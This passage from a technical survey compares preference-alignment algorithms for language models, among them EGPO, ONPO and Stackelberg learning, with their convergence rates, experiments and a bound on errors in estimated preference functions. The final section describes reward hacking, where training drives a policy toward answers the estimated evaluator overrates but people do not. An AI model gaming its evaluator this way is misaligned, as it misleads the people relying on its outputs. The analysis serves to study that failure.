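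An extragradient step needs two evaluations of the direction. The optimistic method needs one, because it extrapolates from the last two points:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(2y_t − y_{t−1}),

and likewise for y. In the same game it reduces the distance by 40% in a hundred steps. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, traces this idea to a 1980 paper by Popov, who proved that the last iterate converges when each player takes ordinary gradient steps. For zero-sum games in general, Cai and colleagues give the rate of both methods as 1/√T and note that it is tight. Ordinary gradient steps on probabilities require a projection back to valid distributions, though, which Zhou and colleagues point out is intractable for a neural network. Methods for language models therefore use multiplicative steps.

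### Two updates per step

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adds a trial step to online mirror descent:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_{t+1/2})),

where m_t is the same geometric mixture of the current and reference policies that Nash-MD uses. The first line is exactly the mirror descent update. The second starts again from m_t but plays against the trial policy.

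Ideally, a policy would respond to its own next version, with π_{t+1} on both sides of the formula. Take logarithms of that ideal update, subtract the equation for the regularised equilibrium π*_β, weight each answer by π_{t+1}(y) − π*_β(y), and add up. The preference terms cancel, because one policy's margin over the other is the other's deficit. What remains implies

KL(π*_β, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β, π_t).

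This update defines π_{t+1} in terms of itself, so it can't be computed directly. EGPO uses the trial policy in place of π_{t+1} in the definition, and Zhou and colleagues prove that it keeps the same factor of 1 − ηβ if η is at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers. With three answers and β = 0.01, a hundredfold reduction takes about 3,200 steps, compared with about 46,000 under the mirror descent bound.

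For text, N is so large that this limit on η would allow almost no progress, but exact updates don't need the limit. The error from using the trial policy is at most (η/2) · [KL(π_{t+1/2}, π_t) + KL(π_{t+1}, π_{t+1/2})], and the full inequality has negative terms that offset this error whenever η ≤ 1/(β + 1/2). At that step size, a hundredfold reduction takes 26 steps at β = 0.1 and 233 at β = 0.01, regardless of the number of answers. The number of steps grows as 1/β instead of 1/β².

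In practice, updates use estimated win rates. If the estimates have independent errors of variance about σ², Zhou and colleagues prove that convergence continues at the same rate down to a noise floor. The floor is 4σ² log(3N)/β for KL(π*_β, π_T) and 8σ² log(3N)/(ηβ²) for the divergence in the opposite direction. Averaging n comparisons gives a σ² of at most 1/(4n). With three answers and β = 0.1, lowering the first floor to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per answer at every evaluation. Lowering the second to 0.01 takes about 310,000 at the theorem's largest step size. Smaller steps should average out more of the noise, but neither floor falls as η gets smaller, so both bounds are probably loose.

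EGPO can also approach the equilibrium of the original game. With a uniform reference policy over N answers, each KL penalty is at most β log N. Zhou and colleagues set β = ε/(4 log N), so that the penalties account for at most half of a target duality gap ε. They prove that the last policy reaches this target after about 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. In the A, B, C example, their bounds give about 16,000 steps for an exploitability of 0.01 and 230,000 for 0.001. Averaged multiplicative weights needs about 5,500 and 550,000 rounds for the same targets, so EGPO has the better guarantee only for the stricter one.

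The developer has to choose ε before training, and training longer does not remove the remaining bias. Shrinking the penalty during training avoids this, but Cai and colleagues report that the best known guarantee for such a schedule is only about T^(−1/4).

### One gradient step instead of an inner loop

EGPO avoids the inner optimisation loop of many earlier methods by using a version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a 2023 method that fits differences in log-probability to differences in win rate. For an opponent μ, the loss is the average over pairs (y, y') of

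[log(π(y)/π(y')) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (P(y beats μ) − P(y' beats μ))/β]².

Suppose the policy has one free parameter θ(y) per answer, equal to its log-probability up to a constant, and the pairs come uniformly from all N answers. Then the gradient is

(4/N) · [θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − P(y beats μ)/β],

plus a constant that is the same for every answer and so has no effect on the policy. A single gradient step of size ηβN/4 is therefore exactly a mirror descent update. EGPO takes one such step with μ = π_t to get the trial policy, returns to the parameters of π_t, and takes another with μ = π_{t+1/2}. Comparing both answers in a pair with a third answer drawn from μ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so the method does not need accurate win rates for each answer.

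Uniform sampling is the method's main weakness, because a uniformly random string is almost always gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. This approximation breaks the exact equivalence, as do a neural network's shared parameters.

Their language-model experiment used one two-billion-parameter Gemma model as the preference function and another as the starting policy. They trained with each method for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset, then kept the two checkpoints per method that did best against the reference policy. EGPO's two checkpoints beat the reference policy 76.9% and 77.4% of the time. The ranges below cover both checkpoints of each method.

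| Opposing method | Its win rate against the reference policy | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD, rewritten with the IPO loss | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Online mirror descent, rewritten with the IPO loss | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

The two versions of Nash-MD differ more in performance than most of the algorithms do. The rewritten version beat the policy-gradient version about 71% of the time, so implementation mattered more here than the choice between convergence theorems. EGPO's lead over Magnetic Preference Optimization is narrow. The same preference model supplied the training signal, selected the checkpoints and judged the results, so the figures measure how well each method optimised that model, not whether people would agree with its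 judgements.

Zhou and colleagues also ran exact updates on small games, where EGPO's error fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its advantage was greatest at β = 0.01. With stronger penalties, online mirror descent did about as well, which fits the linear last-iterate rate that Liu and colleagues proved for it.

### ONPO and its last policy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply the optimistic idea to the original preference game, without KL penalties. Their method, ONPO, keeps an auxiliary policy ρ_t and makes two updates:

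π_t(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_{t−1}))

ρ_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_t)).

The first update uses the last round's win rates as a forecast of the current ones. The second corrects the auxiliary policy once the current win rates are known.

The forecast improves the average policy's convergence rate from 1/√T to 1/T. A learner with a good forecast incurs extra regret only when the payoffs change between rounds. In self-play, the payoffs change no faster than the policy. The regret bound also contains a negative term for the policy's movement, which cancels the extra regret when η is at most 1. The exploitability of the average policy is then at most about log N / T. With 2^50 equally likely answers, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 3,500 rounds, compared with 173,000 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

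If the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to ONPO's latest policy shrinks linearly. Zhang and colleagues proved this last-iterate guarantee in the version of their paper published at NeurIPS 2025. In the February 2025 version, they had proved only the average result and warned that last-iterate convergence might fail without KL penalties. The comparison tables of Zhou and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues list no last-iterate guarantee for ONPO, which is accurate only for the February version.

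The added theorem comes directly from a 2020 result by Wei, Lee and colleagues on optimistic multiplicative weights. ONPO's exact updates are optimistic multiplicative weights, so every theorem about one applies to the other. The two differ only in how a network approximates the updates, although Chen and colleagues list them as separate methods with different rates. ONPO minimises a regression loss in an inner loop, while Chen and colleagues take single gradient steps on the IPO loss.

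Uniqueness can easily fail for text, because dividing probability differently between two equivalent paraphrases gives another equilibrium. A fitted preference function will rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties can make linear convergence extremely slow, and the theorem does not specify the constant in the rate.

With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, ONPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 35.3% for INPO and 33.1% for SPPO. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 48.6% to INPO's 44.2%, though INPO was slightly ahead on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard (37.0% to 36.4%). These gains are evidence for the training recipe, but the last-iterate theorem doesn't explain them, because Zhang and colleagues tested sensitivity to η with values from about 67 to 200, several hundred times the theorem's limit.

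### Linear convergence without a penalty

Chen and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability, instead of assuming that the equilibrium is unique. They also require a step size below 1/(2L), where L is the largest winning margin. Under these conditions, the latest policy converges linearly, after a burn-in period, to the equilibrium closest in KL divergence to the starting policy. The method adds no penalty, so the limit is unbiased.

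The A, B, C example satisfies these conditions for every η below 2. In a linear approximation at η = 1, each turn around the equilibrium takes about 72 updates and reduces the KL divergence by 42%. At this rate, reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 takes about 610 updates. Ordinary multiplicative weights instead increases the divergence by about 70% per turn.

The burn-in occurs because the policy can first settle into a near-equilibrium among its common answers, even though a rare answer beats that mixture. The rare answer's log-probability then rises at a steady pace, but the policy changes little until the answer becomes common. If ε is the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium, the bound on the burn-in grows as 1/ε⁶ and the later rate shrinks as ε³. With a thousand answers, ε is at most 0.001, so ε³ is at most one in a billion. Chen and colleagues believe that neither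 bound is tight, and both improve on the exponential dependence on 1/ε in the analysis by Wei, Lee and colleagues.

As with COMAL, the bigger problem is the assumption itself. A single answer that loses to an equilibrium mixture, such as a string of gibberish, rules out any equilibrium with full support. To see why, suppose an equilibrium π has a positive margin over some answer. Any equilibrium π' must tie with π, so the average of π's margins over all answers, weighted by π', is zero. None of these margins is negative, because π is an equilibrium, so π' must give that answer zero weight.

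Full-support equilibria are rare even when no answer is obviously bad. Suppose the margins for all pairs are independent draws from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero. With an even number of answers, a full-support equilibrium almost never exists. With an odd number N, the probability that one exists is 1/2^(N−1), which is one in four for three answers and one in 1,024 for eleven. Chen and colleagues generated most of their test games by choosing random policies and then building preferences that made those policies equilibria, so the full-support assumption held by construction.

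The algorithm can still converge when the assumption is violated. If we add to A, B and C a fourth answer that loses to each of them 70% of the time, its probability falls by a factor of about e^20 in a hundred updates at η = 1, and the algorithm updates the other three almost as it did before. Orabona proves more generally that, with a small enough constant step size, the last iterate converges to an equilibrium even without uniqueness or full support. The theorem applies to exact updates and gives no rate.

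Chen and colleagues confirmed linear convergence on games with ten answers, where regularised methods at β = 0.001 stopped improving at their biased limits. Methods with inner loops, including ONPO, failed to converge with ten inner steps and took three to ten times as long to run. The researchers lacked the resources to test on a language model.

### How slow it can be

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that optimistic multiplicative weights has no last-iterate convergence rate that depends only on the numbers of actions and rounds. For any small δ, they constructed a game with two actions per player in which the duality gap is still a fixed constant after about 1/δ rounds.

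The result carries over to preference games, although their two-action game is not one, because in a preference game with only two answers, either one wins or they tie. If each answer specifies an action for both roles, the two-action game becomes a preference game with four answers, and the updates from a uniform start match the original ones at half the step size.

Three answers are enough to show the mechanism. Let D beat E 50.5% of the time, E beat F 75%, and F beat D 75%. The equilibrium gives D and E 49.5% each and F 1%, so it has full support. Starting from the uniform policy with η = 1, optimistic multiplicative weights produces approximately this:

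| Updates | D | E | F | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 58% |
| 100 | 20% | 80% | under 0.001% | 50.4% |
| 300 | 41% | 59% | under 0.001% | 50.3% |
| 500 | 65% | 35% | under 0.001% | 58% |
| 715 | 83% | 16% | 1% | 67% |

E's probability rises first because E beats F, and F's falls almost to zero. D then slowly gains on E through its half-point advantage. For hundreds of updates the policy is almost unbeatable. D overtakes E at around update 370. F's probability should then start rising again, but it has fallen to about 10^(−16), and its log-probability has to recover first. D overshoots in the meantime, and the policy at update 715 is easier to beat than the uniform one. Later cycles are smaller, and the policy eventually converges. Shrinking D's advantage over E to 0.05 points would make the first cycle roughly ten times as long.

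The outcome could be worse with sampled answers. An exact update multiplies F's probability however small it is, but a developer who samples answers would in practice never see one with probability 10^(−16), and so could not reinforce it directly.

Cai and colleagues attribute the slowness to the algorithm not forgetting old payoffs. In optimistic multiplicative weights, an answer's log-probability is a sum of all its past payoffs, weighted equally. EGPO multiplies the contribution of old payoffs by 1 − ηβ at every step. The KL penalty therefore introduces bias but also makes the policy forget old payoffs, which keeps F from falling to 10^(−16) when β is 0.1.

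Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that each update reduces the KL divergence from a unique full-support equilibrium by an amount proportional to the variance of the payoffs under the current policy. In the D, E, F game, this variance is about 0.004 at the start and 0.000006 at update 300. They also prove a linear rate whose constant is exponentially small in 1/δ, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability, and a lower bound with a similar dependence on δ. The lower bound is compatible with the polynomial dependence that Chen and colleagues found, because it fixes the number of rounds before choosing the game, and those rounds can all fall within the burn-in.

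For games with two actions per player and a full-support equilibrium, *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) gives a convergence rate of T^(−1/6) for the best policy seen during training. Lazarsfeld and colleagues improve this to about 1/√T from a uniform start. Keeping that policy would help, but to identify it, the developer of a language model would have to train a strong opponent for every checkpoint.

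Cai and colleagues' 2025 method avoids the problem by having each player play the running average of an internal sequence of policies. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover the payoffs needed for the internal sequence by subtracting one round's total from the next. The played policy then has a duality gap of order log N / T at every step, with no penalty. A language model would still have to represent that average, so the storage problem of average-iterate methods remains.

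### The methods compared

The rates below assume exact updates and a separate parameter for every answer. The last column refers to the neural-network versions as published.

| Method | Limit point | Proven rate | Average or last policy | Inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Original equilibrium | 1/√T | Average | No, uses reinforcement learning steps |
| SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization | Original equilibrium | 1/√T | Average | Yes |
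| Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization | Original equilibrium, if all players start alike and payoffs are pairwise | 1/√T | Average | Yes |
| Nash-MD | Regularised equilibrium | 1/T | Last | No, one gradient step replaces the exact update |
| Online mirror descent, INPO | Regularised equilibrium | Linear, for small η | Last | Yes for INPO; the IPO loss avoids it |
| Koriyama and Liang's game algorithm | Regularised equilibrium | Linear, faster for nearly transitive preferences | Last | Yes |
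| COMAL, Magnetic Preference Optimization | Original equilibrium | None for the whole procedure | Last | Yes |
| EGPO | Regularised equilibrium | Linear, factor 1 − ηβ | Last | No |
| EGPO with β chosen for a target ε | Within ε of the original equilibrium | About 1/ε steps | Last | No |
| ONPO | Original equilibrium | 1/T for the average; linear for the last policy if the equilibrium is unique | Both | Yes |
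| Optimistic multiplicative weights with the IPO loss | Original equilibrium | Linear after a burn-in if an equilibrium has full support; otherwise as for ONPO | Last | No |
| Playing the running average | Original equilibrium | log N / T | Last, but each policy is an average | No neural version |

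## One policy answers and a second policy improves the answer

Mirror descent and extragradient methods need their corrections because the two players of the preference game move at the same time, so each policy's best response shifts whenever the other policy does. Pásztor and colleagues change the order of play. In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback (SLHF), a leader policy π answers the prompt. A follower policy ω then reads the prompt and the answer y, and writes an answer y' that tries to beat it under a fixed preference function. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective is

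max over π of min over ω of E[P(y beats y')] − β_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref),

where the last term is an average over the leader's answers.

### The leader's problem is ordinary RLHF

For a given y, the follower wants to maximise P(y' beats y) less a KL penalty. This is the standard objective with a fixed reward, so the best reply has the usual exponential form:

ω*(y' | y) ∝ ω_ref(y' | y) · exp(P(y' beats y) / β_F).

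The leader's policy does not appear in this formula. How often the leader gives the answer y makes no difference to the best way of beating it. (The shortcut is not available in the game of Gauthier and colleagues, where the follower is a reward model fitted to the distribution of the policy's answers.)

To find what y is worth to the leader, we put this reply back into the objective. Let Z(y) be the average of exp(−P(y beats y') / β_F) over replies y' from the follower's reference policy. At the best reply, the follower's penalty equals −β_F log Z(y) minus the leader's win rate. The objective also contains the win rate itself, so the two cancel and leave

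r(y) = −β_F log E[exp(−P(y beats y') / β_F)].

The leader therefore maximizes a fixed reward with a KL penalty, and the only solution is π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β_L). If the reference policy gives every answer some probability, so does π*. The follower's reply to every answer then affects the objective, so ω* is also unique.

The reward r is a softened worst-case win rate for y. It is close to y's average win rate against the follower's reference policy when β_F is large, and to y's win rate against the strongest reply when β_F is small. In the A, B, C example with a uniform reference policy, B has the highest reward when β_F is above about 0.47, and A does below that.

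Pásztor and colleagues prove uniqueness by the same two steps, but the leader's reward in their appendix is only the win rate against ω*, without the follower's penalty that the objective contains. The equilibrium is still unique, but their formula gives a slightly different leader. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, derive the version with the logarithm for a wider class of games that includes SLHF. For the A, B, C example, with uniform reference policies and β_L = β_F = 0.1, the two versions compare as follows:

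| Leader's answer | Strongest reply | Win rate against that reply | r(y) | Leader's probability | Probability without the follower's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| B | A | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| C | B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The slip is harmless here, since using the wrong leader lowers the objective by only about 0.001.

### The cycle without penalties

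With both penalties at zero, the follower always gives the strongest reply, and the leader picks the answer that does best against that reply. The leader therefore always answers A, the follower always replies C, and the leader wins 40% of the time. Randomising cannot help the leader, because the follower sees the answer before replying. The Nash mixture of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would win only 34.5% of the time against this follower.

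The ranking reverses when the opponent cannot see the answer. The Nash mixture has zero exploitability, while the SLHF leader's exploitability (0.10) is higher than even the uniform policy's (0.033). A developer who deploys only the leader gets a policy that is consistent but not hard to beat.

The case for SLHF rests more on the follower. Suppose a user can reject an answer and ask for another. Starting from A, the follower proposes C, then B, so everyone sees their favourite within three answers. With three independent draws from the Nash mixture, 69% of people would see their favourite. Pásztor and colleagues make the same comparison for three types of equal size, with figures of 100% and 70%.

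This advantage depends on the cycle. When 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, an unpenalised follower keeps repeating A, because A ties with itself while B loses to it. The minority never sees B, just as under the Nash equilibrium. Asking a trained model to improve its answer may still produce variety in practice, but that variety would not come from the equilibrium.

### StackelbergGDA

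Pásztor and colleagues train the two policies with StackelbergGDA, a form of two-timescale gradient descent-ascent in which the follower learns κ times as fast as the leader. Although the equilibrium has an explicit formula, they compute it with the kind of method that a game formulation might have replaced.

They acknowledge that equal rates already have an average-iterate guarantee when the policies are tables, but give two reasons for separating the rates. Separate rates have succeeded in training actor-critic methods and image generators, and they have stronger guarantees in nonconvex problems. For those guarantees they cite *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024). Its theorems allow the slow player's problem to be nonconvex but require the fast player's problem to be concave, so the leader can be a neural network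 but the follower cannot. They guarantee only an approximate stationary point of the leader's worst-case objective, at a randomly chosen iteration. With noisy gradients and no strong concavity, the bound on gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁸, which is 100 million at ε = 0.1 before constants.

For StackelbergGDA, Pásztor and colleagues claim only average-iterate convergence, with a number of steps that grows as 1/ε². They say that faster last-iterate results do not apply because KL divergence is not strongly convex in ordinary squared distance, but on probabilities it is, since its second derivatives are 1/p and no probability exceeds one. The obstacles are instead that 1/p has no upper limit near zero, and that the follower's gradient for its reply to y is proportional to π(y). The follower can therefore be slow to learn replies to answers that the leader rarely gives. At κ = 5, its reply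 to an answer that the leader gives 1% of the time adapts at only 0.05 times the leader's rate.

Formenti and colleagues show that an inaccurate follower causes an error in the leader's reward of exactly β_F times the KL divergence from the current follower to the best one. In SLHF, an undertrained follower therefore always makes the leader's answers look stronger than they are.

### Convergence without separate timescales

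Formenti and colleagues proved that mirror descent gives last-iterate convergence in this game, a question Pásztor and colleagues had left open. In their algorithm, both players make the same kind of mirror descent update as in the Nash methods. The follower's error shrinks by a factor of 1 − η_F β_F at each step, and the leader's by 1 − η_L β_L.

The theorem requires the follower to be faster than the leader (η_F β_F > η_L β_L), but the proof hardly depends on this condition. The follower's error shrinks at its own rate whatever the leader does. Each step also shrinks the leader's error, then adds at most an amount proportional to a bound on the follower's remaining error. Both errors therefore go to zero even if the two rates are equal or the follower is slower. The slower player determines the overall rate, though a faster follower improves the constants.

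Exact updates can reach the equilibrium in two steps. If η_F = 1/β_F, one update takes the follower to ω*. If η_L = 1/β_L as well, the next update uses the correct reward and takes the leader to π*. No step size does this in the Nash game, where the equilibrium condition has the same policy on both sides.

The game structure lets influence run only from the follower's replies to the leader's reward, so the two policies cannot cycle in response to each other. Because the follower's target stays fixed, it is also much easier to learn than a best response to a changing opponent.

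When β_F is large, a developer could estimate r(y) without training a follower, by sampling replies from the reference policy and computing the average in the formula. But at the 0.001 that Pásztor and colleagues used, a reply that wins one percentage point more often counts about 22,000 times as much in that average. The estimate would depend almost entirely on the best reply in the sample, and it would overstate the reward whenever stronger replies were too rare to appear. Training a follower is a way to find those replies.

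### One network for both roles

The one-way structure is weaker in the language-model version, where Pásztor and colleagues use one network for both roles to save memory. The network receives only the user's prompt when it acts as leader, and also receives the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it when it acts as follower. The ratio κ becomes a weight on the follower's part of a single loss.

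Every update for the leader now also changes the follower, and vice versa. Two-timescale theorems concern two separate sets of variables, so they do not describe this arrangement. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the combined gradient, so a larger κ gives the follower a greater share of each step at the leader's expense. (The printed loss has slips too: the follower's penalty has the opposite sign from the objective, and both penalties use a probability ratio where KL divergence requires its logarithm.)

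Pásztor and colleagues varied κ on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures are preference rates over the starting model on validation prompts:

| Model size | κ | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1 | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| 0.5 billion | 5 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 billion | 10 | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 77.1% | 80.3% |
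| 1.5 billion | 4 | 73.6% | 80.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 5 | 72.0% | 81.8% |

They chose κ = 5 from the values 1, 5 and 10 for the smaller model and kept it for the larger ones. Equal weights gave the best leader at both sizes and also the best follower at 1.5 billion parameters. They did not use the equal-weights model because it answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. This is a fault in the evaluator, which favours short and simple answers, and is not evidence against equal rates as a way to optimise the objective.

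Formenti and colleagues, however, found that training two separate networks was very sensitive to the learning rates and often became unstable. They studied a related game, where the payoff is the disagreement among several preference models. Ordinary warm-up did not help, but training became stable when they raised the ratio gradually from 1 to 2.5 over the first 50 of 500 steps. The exact algorithm converges at any ratio, but the ratio can still matter a lot when networks approximate the algorithm.

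### Results

The main experiment used the 0.5-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues fitted one reward model to each attribute. Their preference function is the share of the five models that favour one answer over another, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better. Among 20 answers to each validation prompt, this function produced at least one cycle for 57% of prompts.

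The leader beat Nash-MD-PG, the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, 50.3% of the time. The follower, which improves the leader's answers, beat Nash-MD-PG 59.4% of the time and the leader 60.5% of the time. The leader's near-tie fits the theory, since in the A, B, C example a policy that always answers A ties exactly with the Nash mixture, but it is weak evidence that either method reached its equilibrium. The follower's win over the leader doesn't test convergence either, because moving second is an advantage by design. A better test would freeze the leader and check whether a newly trained follower could beat it more often than the current one does.

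The follower also has the benefit of a first draft, which some of Pásztor and colleagues' other comparisons allow for. When they asked Nash-MD-PG to improve its own answers, the new answers won only 49.3% of the time, so the instruction alone achieves little. They also let each method answer each prompt twice and kept the answer that was better on a single attribute. Averaged over the attributes, StackelbergGDA then beat the starting model 77.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Nash-MD-PG. These results are good evidence that training the follower helps at this size.

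The advantage did not last in larger models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the leader won only 37.7% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG, and the follower won 51.1%. At 3 billion, the figures were 36.2% and 49.3%, so SLHF needed two answers to roughly match one from Nash-MD-PG. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that tuning κ could narrow the leader's deficit, and note that the 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training ended.

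Formenti and colleagues later compared the two methods at 1.5 billion parameters, using far shorter training runs and a different preference function. A separate judge model preferred the SLHF leader to the Nash policy 54.9% of the time on 500 prompts, with a standard error of at most about 2.2 points. An exact, unpenalised Nash policy could not lose more than half the time under the preference function used to train it, so the Nash run may not have converged, or the judge's preferences may just differ from that function's.

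Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using preferences from a 70-billion-parameter judge. IFEval, in the last column, measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| SLHF leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
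| SLHF follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| DPO from the same start | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

The follower scores 9.5 points higher than the leader on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, which estimates human preference, but 9.8 points lower on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. Training did not cause the drop, since the starting model scored only 59.9% on IFEval when given a draft to improve, and training raised that score by two points. Pásztor and colleagues think the longer context may be responsible, and they propose adding a reward for following instructions that a program can verify.

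## When the preference function is estimated or wrong

The convergence theorems for the Nash and Stackelberg formulations assume the preference function is known. Developers have to estimate it, so training at best reaches the equilibrium policy for the estimated function. How well that policy does under people's actual preferences depends on where the estimate is wrong.

### The transfer bound

Let P be the true preference function and P̂ the estimate, and suppose the two differ by at most ε on every pair of answers. Let π̂ be an equilibrium policy under P̂. Then for any opponent π,

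P(π beats π̂) ≤ P̂(π beats π̂) + ε ≤ 1/2 + ε.

The first step holds because a win rate is an average over pairs of answers, and an average error cannot exceed the largest one. The second follows from the definition of an equilibrium. If training stops early, at a policy with exploitability δ under P̂, the bound becomes 1/2 + δ + ε. The same argument works with KL penalties, because they depend on the policies and not on P.

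The bound is nearly tight. In the A, B, C example, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%. Suppose the estimate is exact except that it has C beating A only 49% of the time, so ε is 0.11. Under the estimate, A beats both B and C, so π̂ always answers A. C actually beats A 60% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.10.

Convergence theorems are about δ. A linearly convergent method can make δ negligible in a few hundred steps, after which only ε matters. A convergence proof therefore does not rule out reward hacking, in which training finds answers that the evaluator rates highly but people do not.

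### Accuracy on average is not enough

Nobody can guarantee a small ε, because it is a maximum over all pairs of possible texts. Fitting a preference function controls the average error on pairs like those in the data. Optimisation then shifts probability towards the answers with the highest estimated win rates, which may be high because the answers are good or because the estimates are wrong. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes this effect for Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. As N grows, the estimated reward of the chosen answer keeps rising while its true quality can fall.

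The same thing happens to an equilibrium. Suppose an answer G has probability 0.0001 under the reference policy and loses to every other answer 95% of the time, but the estimate has it winning 60% of the time. The other answers all tie with each other, and the estimate is right about them. The unpenalised equilibrium computed from this estimate always answers G. For pairs drawn from the reference policy, the estimate's root-mean-square error is only 0.008, so no ordinary test set would reveal the problem.

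The KL penalty helps, if it is strong enough:

| β | Probability of G at equilibrium | True win rate of the best opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 81% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A quantity called coverage makes this general. For a policy π, let C(π) be the sum over answers of π(y)² / π_ref(y). It is 1 for the reference policy and 1/q for a policy that always gives an answer whose reference probability is q. If s is the root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error in the win rate between π and π' to

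s · √(C(π) · C(π')).

In the example, C is 10,000 for the policy that always answers G and about 1 for an opponent that never answers G. The formula bounds the error at 0.78, and the actual error is 0.55. A KL penalty keeps C(π) below e^(1/β) at the regularised equilibrium. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was. That limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01.

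### What data an equilibrium needs

With a fixed reward, the data need to cover only one good policy. A cautious learner can give low reward estimates to every answer it knows little about, and a well-covered good policy will still score well. Learning an equilibrium also requires data on the answers that could beat it, which may be bad in every other respect.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers. X always beats Y, X and Z tie, and Y beats Z by a tiny unknown margin. Only comparisons between Y and Z can show that Z is beatable, so a learner that drops Y early because it always loses to X will never find this out. In an ordinary best-answer problem, sampling Z is enough to learn how good Z is.

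Hosseini and colleagues quantify this difference. Their methods leave the language model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. Best-of-Nash draws N answers from the reference policy, compares every pair using P̂, and computes the exact equilibrium of the resulting N × N game by linear programming. It then samples the reply from that equilibrium. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic mirror descent updates and averages the policies.

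Their proof splits the final error into three parts:

- the error left from solving the estimated game
- the estimation error s, multiplied by coverage
- the chance that the best opposing answer is missing from the sample.

The relevant coverage, C, is the largest C(π) of any policy, which is one over the probability of the rarest answer. With at least 4 log(2/s) · C samples, the duality gap is at most 3sC for Best-of-Nash and 5sC for Nash Mirror Descent. For a fixed reward, Hosseini and colleagues cite a best achievable error proportional to √C(π*), where π* is the single policy the learner wants to match. With a thousand equally likely answers, the multiplier is 1,000 for the game and at most about 32 for the reward, although the two estimation errors are in different units.

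With ten equally likely answers and s = 0.01, the theorem requires 212 samples to guarantee that Best-of-Nash has a gap of at most 0.3. Nash Mirror Descent needs 113 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most 0.5. Solving the game more precisely could remove at most the first of the three parts.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues construct an estimate in which one answer narrowly beats all the others, and two possible sets of true preferences. In the first, that answer beats a particular rival by a wider margin, and in the second it loses to that rival. The estimate is equally far from both, so an algorithm can do no better than split its probability evenly. This gives a lower bound of sC / (2√2), or 0.035 in the ten-answer case. All of the estimate's error is on the one pair that decides the equilibrium, so it is small when averaged over a hundred pairs.

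For text, C is so large that the guarantee is useless in practice. Actual samples are far smaller than the theorem requires, which may even be an advantage. An answer like G, with probability 0.0001, appears in only 0.6% of samples of 64, so the method can seldom choose it. However, good answers that are equally rare are seldom sampled either.

Hosseini and colleagues tested 64 samples per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate judge model compared the results with reference answers from each dataset:

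| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
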